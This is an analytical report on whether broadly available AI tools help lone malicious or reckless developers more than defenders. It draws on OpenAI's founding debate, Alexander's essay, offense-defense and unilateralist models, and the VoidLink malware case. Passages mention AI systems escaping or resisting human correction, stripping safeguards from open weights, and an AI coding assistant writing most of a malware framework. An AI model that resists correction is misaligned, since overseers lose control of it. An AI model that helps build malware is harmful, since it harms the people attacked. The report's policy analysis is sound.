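# Widely Available AI Tools and Misuse by a Single Developer

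## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools help people write software, adapt existing AI models and design biological molecules, and anyone with a computer and an internet connection can now get capable ones. A single developer can use them to make something harmful. In this report, a single developer is one person who works alone or nearly so and decides what to build. Everyone else can use the same tools to find flaws in programs, check code, inspect AI systems and detect attacks. People who work on AI, computer security and biology disagree about which effect is larger. This matters because the companies that build the most capable tools must decide whether to release them to the public, to a chosen few, or not at all.

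### Dr. Evil and the many good AIs

The argument took roughly its present shape in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a group of engineers and investors launched OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT. Steven Levy, a journalist at *Wired*, interviewed Musk and Altman. Altman said that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy then asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called this an excellent question that the founders had "debated quite a bit".

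In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman answered that humanity copes with its Dr. Evils because most people are good and can act together against the few who are not. He thought a great many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He compared this with only one alternative, a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If that AI went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

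Musk went further and treated wide access as a defense in its own right. He told Levy that the best protection against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", a line that Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, copied from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from the same book, traces the idea to a small dinner in Palo Alto, where Musk and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would check one another. Musk wanted something like a Linux of AI, after the free operating system that anyone may copy and change. The corporation he had in mind was Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 despite his attempt to stop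 the sale.

So the founders had one policy for two dangers, a monopoly and a Dr. Evil, and most of what they said applies to the monopoly. Many AIs may well be safer than one all-powerful AI, but that doesn't settle whether giving a powerful tool to everybody is safer than leaving it with, say, five cautious laboratories.

In private the founders were more guarded than Altman sounded in the interview. Three weeks before the launch, in a letter included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the launch statement as saying that the founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from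 Alexander's quotation of the statement a few days later, and safety is the central issue in his reply.

### Dr. Amoral

Alexander published that reply on 17 December 2015. It opens with a parable in which a group of elites in the 1920s fear that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine. A small mistake in assembly would blow up the hemisphere. The elites declare victory over monopoly and send the instructions to every household in the world. A builder's mistake could then cause the disaster even if nobody meant any harm.

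He then proposed setting Dr. Evil aside and imagining a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, a scenario he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first.

Alexander writes that openness lets "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research". Suppose everyone who knows the principles takes the same time to build the AI, and testing it takes a further time *t*. A careful team with a head start of *L* finishes before a developer who skips the tests only if *L* is greater than *t*. Publishing the principles sets *L* to zero, so the developer who skips the tests finishes first, however short the tests are.

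Altman's point that most people are good offers little reassurance here, because the outcome of the race depends on the most extreme developer, not the average one. If a thousand developers hold the plans and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of skipping the tests, the chance that at least one skips them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent.

The same inequality shows a weakness in Alexander's case, because secrecy helps only if the careful team is ahead by more than the testing time. Alexander hoped that the smartest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, but by the end of the essay he doubted it. People in the field had given him the impression that several Dr. Amorals were already rushing forward, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who could not otherwise keep up. If he was right, keeping AI research closed would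 not have protected anyone either.

His larger objection was that the founders' answer works only if AI improves slowly, so that many people have systems of about the same strength and time to respond to one another. Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. There would then be hardly any time when everyone had a useful AI of their own, and so hardly any time when the good ones could police the bad ones.

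The founders' answer also depends on AI doing what its user wants. Alexander complained that Altman and Levy both talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". He joked that if Dr. Evil really could control the first superintelligence, we should cry tears of joy, because we had no right to expect that anyone could control it. Ordinary programs go wrong all the time, but the damage stays small because somebody fixes them, as Google does when Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff. Alexander feared a system capable enough to resist correction.

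Put together, his two assumptions give four possible worlds:

| | People can control the AI | People cannot reliably control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Many AIs of similar strength exist. The worry is who owns them, and openness makes the most sense. | Alexander did not take up this case separately. |
| **Fast progress** | Dr. Evil is a real danger, and open publication arms him. | The careless developer gets there first, and nobody controls the result. |

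Alexander conceded the top left corner to OpenAI. Which corner he thought we live in depends a little on the copy. In the blog version, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, he only asked what would follow if progress were not slow and control not easy. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted, Alexander said outright that he expected AI to advance very quickly and to be very hard to control. (He revised his view of open release in 2026.)

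The top right corner arguably best fits AI since 2015. Models have improved over years rather than overnight, and developers still cannot fully predict what their models will do. In that corner, a careless release does damage, but other people have some time to notice and respond. Neither Altman nor Alexander had much evidence about whether they could respond well enough.

Alexander's argument about monopoly was his least persuasive. He thought governments would break up an AI company that grew too strong, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft, and that rich people owning better AI was not nearly as bad as human extinction. The first claim assumes that a government would notice in time. He admitted that Dr. Evil would be worth worrying about if an obedient AI could outgrow the US military before anyone reacted. He took this as another reason not to hand out the research, but a supporter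 of OpenAI could just as easily have taken it as a reason not to leave the research with one company.

### "It will make sense to start being less open"

The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, replied. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the full thread from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

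Sutskever accepted the argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. He added that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should share the benefits, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

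People often cite this email without its exact date. Fortune (2024) dated it only to 2016, and OpenAI (2024) quoted it without a date in the body of a public statement against Musk's lawsuit. Both copies of the thread date it to 2 January 2016, about three weeks after the launch. The date shows that the founders were ready to abandon full openness almost from the start, before they had a powerful system to withhold.

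In the email, Sutskever defended sharing everything in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, but the reason he gave was recruitment. He did not claim that sharing made anyone safer. The dangerous person he described would need a great deal of hardware, which few people working alone have. Alexander's Dr. Amoral had a supercomputer too. Whether one person could do it with less hardware is a separate question.

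The founders also kept the many-AIs argument. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that many agents of about the same capability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. He also acknowledged in the draft that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

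### Malice and recklessness

Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral represent two flaws in a developer's values. Dr. Evil is malicious and wants to cause harm, while Dr. Amoral is reckless and does not care enough to prevent it. A reckless developer could have tested properly but did not bother, whereas an unlucky one tests properly and still misses something. Sutskever's word "unscrupulous" covers both Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral, and much later writing about "bad actors" also fails to distinguish them. The distinction matters because a defense that works against one can fail against the other.

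The threat of prison may deter someone who knows he is planning a crime, but it has little effect on a reckless developer, because he expects no harm. A court can make him pay for the damage afterwards, which helps somewhat after a database leak but very little after a pandemic.

Screening requests for bad intent has a similar gap. A company may notice a customer who asks for help with an attack, but a reckless developer's requests look like everybody else's because he is building an ordinary product badly. Warnings, safe default settings and automatic tests catch a good deal of carelessness at low cost, but a malicious person switches them off. Inspection is also easier against carelessness because a reckless developer has no reason to hide his work, but somebody has to look at it before he launches it.

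Altman's many good AIs are a defense designed for a malicious attacker with a target, and it works only if others have enough time to step in. It can also contain an accident that unfolds slowly and leaves the means of responding intact. It offers no protection against a single irreversible mistake, however many users mean well.

Malice is at least as serious a problem, although Alexander nearly concluded that it was the lesser one. A malicious person picks the target and the moment, and can do serious damage with a tool far too weak to escape anyone's control. Dr. Amoral could cause a catastrophe only if somebody can build a system that is dangerous by itself, a breakthrough Dr. Evil does not need. Lone attackers have already used today's AI tools.

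### The tools and the terms

When Altman promised openness in 2015, he had research and source code in mind. People now often share a finished product instead, which changes what the recipient can do.

An *AI design tool* is an AI system that helps a person design or build something technical. Three kinds matter here. *Coding agents* write programs, run them and correct the errors. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal (the window in which a programmer types commands), so its user can set a goal and leave much of the work to it. *Tools for adapting AI models* let a developer change how an existing model behaves, which costs far less than building one from nothing. *Biological design tools* are models trained on biological data, such as the sequences of known proteins, that propose new molecules with properties the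 user asks for. All three have far more honest uses than harmful ones, but the harmful and protective uses of each can look much alike. For example, a coding agent that finds a flaw in a program does the same work whether its user means to repair the flaw or exploit it.

How a person gets access matters as much as what the tool can do. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The provider can watch how people use it, refuse requests, fix faults for everyone at once and close an account. By 2024 OpenAI chiefly meant this kind of access when it spoke of broad access, and it pointed to a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people used. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's behavior. Alexander's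 Dr. Amoral still had to turn plans into a working system, which was the most expensive step he faced. Someone who downloads weights can skip that step and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, but a developer who wants to cause harm can fine-tune one too. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from helping with harm. People who download open weights can remove the safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall the weights. In Alexander's example, Google kept the faults of Google Maps small by quietly patching them, but a publisher cannot patch a copy of a model on someone else's machine.

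The last term, *uplift*, turns the quarrel of 2015 into something researchers can measure. It is how much an AI tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the same person without it. If 5 in 100 beginners could finish a task with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 in 100 could finish it with an AI tool added, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. The comparison with existing means is essential because a tool that explains how to do something dangerous adds little if a library book explains it equally well. Defenders get uplift too, and Altman's answer to Levy amounts to a bet that their uplift will be enough to counter misuse.

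## When does giving everyone the same tool favor the defenders?

Altman's answer to Levy relies on good people vastly outnumbering bad ones. Whether that is enough depends on how much the tool helps each attacker and on how everyone else's efforts combine.

### Counting attackers

A small model makes this easier to see. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real tool. Suppose that *N* people have a tool and that a share *q* of them would use it to attack somebody. Each attacker makes *a* attempts a year. An attempt that meets no defense succeeds with probability *s*, and defenders stop a share *d* of all attempts. Then:

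Expected successful attacks a year = *N* × *q* × *a* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

If a tool has 10 million users and one in a million would attack once a year, there would be ten attempts a year. If *s* is 0.1, one of the ten would succeed without any defense. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, that falls to 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. The table shows how this rate changes as the tool improves and spreads.

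| Situation | Attacks a year if *d* stays at 0.9 | *d* needed to hold attacks at 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The tool raises *s* to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Ten times as many people also have it | 5 | 0.998 |
| Each attacker also automates 100 attempts a year | 500 | 0.99998 |

The seemingly modest improvement from 0.9 to 0.998 means that one attempt in 500 gets through, down from one in ten.

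The 9,999,990 peaceful users enter the formula only through *d*. If they all use the tool for tasks unrelated to security, they don't make anyone safer. Altman is right only if the share of attempts that succeed falls at least as fast as the number of attackers and their skill grow. If ten times as many users cut that share to a tenth, the number of successful attacks stays the same. If the share falls only with the square root of the number of users, it drops to about a third, and successful attacks roughly triple.

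The model makes three important simplifications. It treats *q* as fixed, though an easy tool may tempt people who wouldn't have taken the trouble before. It treats attempts as independent, though defenders who miss one attack will often miss every copy of it. It also ignores that the provider of a hosted model can lower *a* by closing accounts, which a publisher of open weights can't do.

### Average losses and single disasters

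For harms that people can recover from, the average loss is a sensible guide. Suppose a successful attack costs $10 million and the tool is worth $1 a year to each of its 10 million users. At 0.1 successful attacks a year, the average annual loss is $1 million and the benefit is $10 million. Even at 0.5 attacks a year, the benefit is twice the loss. Some victims lose more than they gain, but insurance or compensation can spread the cost. Defenders can also study each attack and raise *d* before the next.

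None of that works for a catastrophe, where what matters is the chance that it ever happens. If successful attacks occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. At 0.1 a year, that is 9.5 percent in the first year and 86 percent over 20 years. A society might tolerate that rate for stolen card numbers, but not for an engineered pandemic. To keep the 20-year chance down to 1 percent, the rate has to be about 0.0005 a year, so even at the starting rate of one attempt a year, defenders would need to stop 99.95 percent of attempts without learning from a first failure.

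### Dykes, walls and careless programmers

How *d* changes with more people depends on the kind of defense. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the main distinction in 1983. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, a low island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so the smallest contribution determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

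Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security, using the example of a city wall. If the city's safety depends on the wall's total strength, every builder's work adds to it. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, the worst builder determines how safe the city is. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, its safety depends on the best builder.

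In the two extreme cases, adding people lowers the chance of success when everyone must succeed and raises it when one success is enough. If 200 people each guard one link of a chain, and each does it properly with probability 0.99, the whole chain holds with probability 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent. If 200 people each have a 1 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of them spots it is about 87 percent.

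Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, sorted some familiar tasks this way. Whether a program is correct can depend on the most careless programmer who worked on it, while testing can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and some protections come down to one champion. They drew the practical lesson that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers. The same sorting works outside software:

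| Defense | Whose effort decides | More people with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program without flaws | The most careless programmer | Makes it harder |
| Searching a program for flaws | Everyone's together | Helps |
| Writing the repair, or designing a vaccine | The most capable group | Helps |
| Installing the repair on every machine in a network | The slowest administrator | Makes it harder |
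| Keeping a dangerous model unpublished | The least cautious person who has it | Makes it harder |

So Altman's many good people are an asset in searching for flaws and designing repairs, and largely beside the point in keeping a secret.

Varian's results give less reason for optimism about searching than the table does, because volunteers tend to leave the work to someone else. When total effort counts and people choose freely, the person who benefits most relative to the effort required does all the work and the others free ride. If everyone is identical, adding more people leaves the total effort unchanged. A larger group helps only because it is more likely to include someone who cares a great deal or finds the work easy. AI tools could help by making the work easier, whether or not they also bring in more people.

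On the island, free riding is less tempting because anyone who neglects their dyke gets flooded too. This assumes that everyone wants to prevent a flood, but Dr. Evil would open his dyke on purpose, and Dr. Amoral wouldn't check whether a flood was coming. Varian found that a negligence rule, under which anyone who took less than a set level of care pays for the damage, can induce the right effort in the weakest-link case. Making people pay regardless of how much care they took does not work in general. A negligence rule might lead Dr. Amoral to take more care if he expected a court to hold him liable.

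Brooks objected that the island isn't a weakest-link case, because a nervous resident can build a dyke around his own land. If two residents share a square island, the nervous one builds along three lengths instead of two, and his neighbor's laziness no longer matters to him. This wastes some effort, since the two build five lengths when four would have protected the whole island. Computer networks allow similar self-protection, since a hospital that can't trust its suppliers' machines can separate its own from them, but it is much harder to wall oneself off from an airborne disease.

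Varian also added an attacker to the model, and the result depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker's is lower, he keeps attacking and the defender has to make as much effort as he can. Suppose a unit of effort costs the defender 2 and safety is worth 100 to him, while a unit of effort costs the attacker 1 and success is worth 20. The ratios are 0.02 and 0.05, so the attacker gives up. A tool that halves both costs also halves both ratios, so he still gives up. But if the tool halves the defender's cost and cuts the attacker's to a tenth, the ratios become 0.01 and 0.005, and the attacker continues. An attacker who values destruction enormously already has a tiny ratio, so raising his costs may never deter him.

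### Why attackers can gain first and lose later

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or limit the damage. Many definitions treat it as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that this needn't hold. For example, a defender who can afford only half of a border wall gets very little protection, because the enemy can walk through the gap. Doubling his budget closes the gap and far more than doubles his protection.

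Their software example concerns *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let a program contain *F* flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw until none are left. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender *D*, and what one finds has no connection with what the other finds. Then:

Expected zero days = min(*F*, *A*) × (*F* − min(*F*, *D*)) / *F*

The first factor in the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The middle column below shows the formula's results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The right-hand column assumes that each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws, picked at random.

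| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the attackers benefit until each side has found half of them, and after that the defenders benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They suggest treating a better flaw-finding tool as extra effort by everyone, in which case it would help attackers at first and defenders later.

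The right-hand column shows that when both sides find the same number of flaws, the chances of an intruder who needs just one way in barely change until the defenders have found every flaw. Defenders do better if they outspend him. If he finds one of the ten flaws and they find nine, his chance is 10 percent. If they find three flaws for each one he finds, the expected number of zero days never rises above about 0.8.

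Giving everyone the same tool may also help defenders. Two people who run the same program over the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no longer a zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap favors the defender and might even cancel the attacker's early gains. If both sides get an identical list, the attacker has nothing left once the defender has fixed every flaw on it. Researchers disagree about how much overlap there was before AI tools. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders find, and a 2017 RAND study partly supported him, but Anderson and Moore cite work on the FreeBSD operating system in which rediscovery looked likely.

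The model also leaves out two things that favor attackers. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless once a defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to repair it and get the repair installed. The model also holds the number of flaws constant, while coding agents rapidly produce new code that can contain new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

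Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that are enough for other kinds of attack to follow the same curve. The first is that a fully defended point holds. The second is that the defender can cover every point with enough investment. The third is that some lower level of investment leaves gaps the attacker can exploit. The fourth is that the attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fails otherwise.

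Missile defense probably breaks the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If a ship fires two interceptors at each of ten missiles, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, 2.5 missiles get past on average. If both sides double, 5 get past, so growth favors the attacker at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. A virus that no vaccine or drug can stop would fail the first condition, and extra spending on both sides might then never start to favor the defender.

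### Who gains from publication

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides already have the tool. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked who gains when someone publishes research. They wrote after a dispute over the text generator GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld the full version in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it.

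Publishing knowledge adds little risk if attackers would have discovered it themselves or got it from one another, if they can't understand it, or if they would need a great deal more to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps people who were nearly skilled enough to reach it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Many single developers must fall into the last two groups.

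Researchers deciding whether to publish often say that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that they set this aside and ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is reasonable for a field that can keep to a rule, but it is harder to follow when a rival has already announced a release date.

The same tests of prior knowledge and ability apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These tests favor defenders when the problem is a software flaw. The software's maker can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it worldwide. Defenders are worse off in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary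 key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment favors defenders even less, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help it build shelters against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the harder cases more often than software flaws do, because AI can stand in for people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Detectors are only a partial defense. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting fake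 voices might also require monitoring everyone's calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded from this that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in "a significant fraction of cases". That was fair for the impersonation and fake text they had in mind, but it fits today's coding agents less well, because whether a tool uses AI seems to matter less than whether somebody can repair what it attacks. Software is the easiest to repair, so by their tests a tool that finds software flaws belongs closer to computer security than to voice fraud. A tool that designs biological molecules may belong closer to voice fraud, at least where no treatment exists.

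### When nobody means any harm

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that much of this also applies to accidents. They mention the Morris worm, which a graduate student expected to be harmless but which spread far more aggressively than he intended after he released it. With accidents, people can often fix the technology itself, before or after release, instead of protecting everyone from it.

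Somebody still has to decide that the tool is ready, and the more people who can each make that decision alone, the greater the risk that one of them releases it too early. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why. It considers a group of people who all want the best for everyone and can each take some step on their own. In one example, scientists looking for an HIV vaccine have accidentally made a form of the virus that spreads through the air, and any of them could publish the finding. Suppose that publishing would be a mistake. Each scientist judges its value with some error, and the finding gets published if even one of them is optimistic enough.

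As with the thousand developers who might skip their tests, if each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly going ahead with a release, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1 percent, the chance of a mistaken release is 4.9 percent with five developers, 39.5 percent with 50, and 99.3 percent with 500. If better testing tools cut *p* to 0.1 percent, the chance with 500 developers drops to 39 percent. That is a large gain, but the risk is still eight times that from five developers with the old tools.

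These figures are too pessimistic because they assume that developers make mistakes independently. Developers read the same warnings and may run the same tests, so their mistakes overlap, and 500 developers don't amount to 500 separate chances of a mistake. The curse also works in reverse, because good projects are stopped too often when any one person can block them. That is a reason for caution about giving every cautious official a veto.

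Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests, for instance by talking to the others first or deferring to the group. This advice suits a conscientious person who might be wrong, but Dr. Amoral, who has the highest *p*, is the least likely to follow it.

### The black ball

Bostrom took the argument to its extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with materials as common as glass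 and metal. Alexander's Model T bomb is nearly the same thought experiment.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

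In the model above, if nuclear bombs were easy to make, *s* would be near 1 and *d* near 0, leaving only *N* × *q*. If one person in a hundred million wanted to destroy everything, a world of 8 billion would contain 80 such people. The good majority could use its numbers only to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom therefore considers extreme forms of prevention. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software monitors around the clock. He acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny permanent, and he doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident that it's false. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres cited Bostrom's serious consideration of global surveillance as a sign of how dangerous longtermism can become. The objection has force even for someone who accepts Bostrom's urn analogy,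 because a worldwide surveillance system is also a powerful tool in a few hands, and whoever runs it may have flawed values too.

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) suggests that a complex civilization might break down through many interacting failures, even without a single catastrophic invention. Watching only for such inventions could therefore miss the danger.

The hypothesis itself has weaknesses. No period of safety, however long, can refute a claim about what will happen "at some point". The urn metaphor also implies that inventions arrive at random, but people have some control over what they invent and in what order. Bostrom accepts this and favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine platform that arrives before an easy way to make viruses could turn a black ball gray by limiting the harm those viruses do. For the question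 of wide access, the hypothesis is most useful as a limiting case, in which an attack is so easy to carry out, irreversible and impossible to block that having many well-meaning users provides no defense. Whether any existing AI tool comes close to enabling such an attack is an empirical question.

### Lists of advantages

Most of the recent theory is about cyber conflict, which is far from that limit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Arguments in the same row of this table don't correspond to each other.

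| For defenders | For attackers |
|---|---|
| They determine the digital terrain | They need only one success |
| They can be resilient | They choose whom to strike |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can provision local resources | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense requires reliability |
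| An attack takes time | Defense has more bureaucracy |
| An attack risks escalation | Defense has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers are illegitimate | Defense has systemic vulnerabilities |

Altman's head count is one of eighteen items on the list. Two others, that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defense, appear to contradict each other, but both can be true. If a network has five layers and each independently stops 60 percent of attempts, about 1 percent get through all five. An attacker who can make 300 attempts still has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, unless someone notices the earlier attempts and stops the attacker. Defenders' view of their own networks is therefore one of the more valuable items on the list.

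Not everything in the table applies to a single developer. The risk of escalation worries him less than it worries governments. He has the advantage of no bureaucracy, but he also has no colleagues, so an attack that takes a team months may be out of his reach. AI agents could change that more than anything else in the table, by doing the work of colleagues and reducing the time an attack takes. Lohn considered how different degrees of AI progress would affect each argument and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI helps offense or defense.

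Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that harmful uses of AI are often easier to build, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and cooperation than protecting everything. They add that the same system may favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, judged that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance, by letting them work at larger scale and respond to attacks as they happened.

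CNAS also described three ways the advantage could shift to attackers. The most capable models might become expensive to run. If a thorough check costs $500 a program, an attacker can pay to check just one, while a company with 2,000 programs needs $1 million to check them all. Agents might carry out whole attacks at machine speed, without waiting for a human. And models might remain unreliable, which hurts defenders more. If a bank lets an agent repair its payment system, one bad repair in a thousand could bring the system down, whereas an attacker whose agent fails 999 times in a thousand has mostly just lost some computing time.

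## What have lone attackers built with AI tools so far?

Since the summer of 2025, security companies and AI developers have published detailed accounts of people working alone who used AI agents to break into computers. Most rely on session logs, which record what the user typed and what the coding agent did in response. The logs are good evidence of what the AI did, but much weaker evidence of what the person could have done without it.

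In a 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, distinguished skill, which is what a person knows how to do, from ability, which is what they can get done. He had argued since his book *Secrets and Lies* (2000) that software separates the two, because once somebody has turned an attack into a program, other people can run it without understanding it. If the target is set up in a way the program's author didn't plan for, an unskilled user is stuck, but an AI agent can examine the target and adjust.

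An AI tool could speed up attackers who are already skilled, or it could enable people who have no skill, and the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each make ten attempts a year and succeed once in ten, for a total of 100 successful attacks. A tool that doubles their pace adds another 100. If the tool also lets 10,000 unskilled people make ten attempts each, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, it adds 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the people in the recorded cases were skilled.

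### Skilled developers in a hurry

VoidLink is the best documented case of a skilled person working faster with AI tools. It is a malware framework, a set of components for taking hidden control of Linux servers, especially cloud servers. The security company Check Point first thought a coordinated team had built it over many months. Its investigators then found source code, plans and test reports in a directory the developer had left open on a server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, describes what they found.

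The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, divided the work among three teams over 20 weeks, and other documents described a 30-week project. But a test report from 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is over 12,000 lines a day, far more than three teams of ordinary size could write and check by hand. The plans were also uniform and exhaustive, like text from a language model. Check Point concluded that an AI coding assistant had written the plans and then most of the code, and that the three teams were fictional.

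The investigators tested this by giving the recovered plans to a coding assistant of the same kind, which gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. This is good evidence that an AI could have written VoidLink from those plans, but little evidence about whether a beginner could have built it with AI, because the investigators started with a finished design that the developer had to work out. The developer also gave the AI a small existing codebase and an outline of the architecture, and had to test the results and correct the specifications. Check Point attributed VoidLink to a capable developer and contrasted it with earlier AI-written malware, most of which came from inexperienced people or copied existing tools.

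The 30-week estimate for VoidLink came from the AI's own plan, and nobody measured how long the developer would have taken without AI. Comparing that estimate with the one week it took therefore doesn't establish a thirtyfold speedup.

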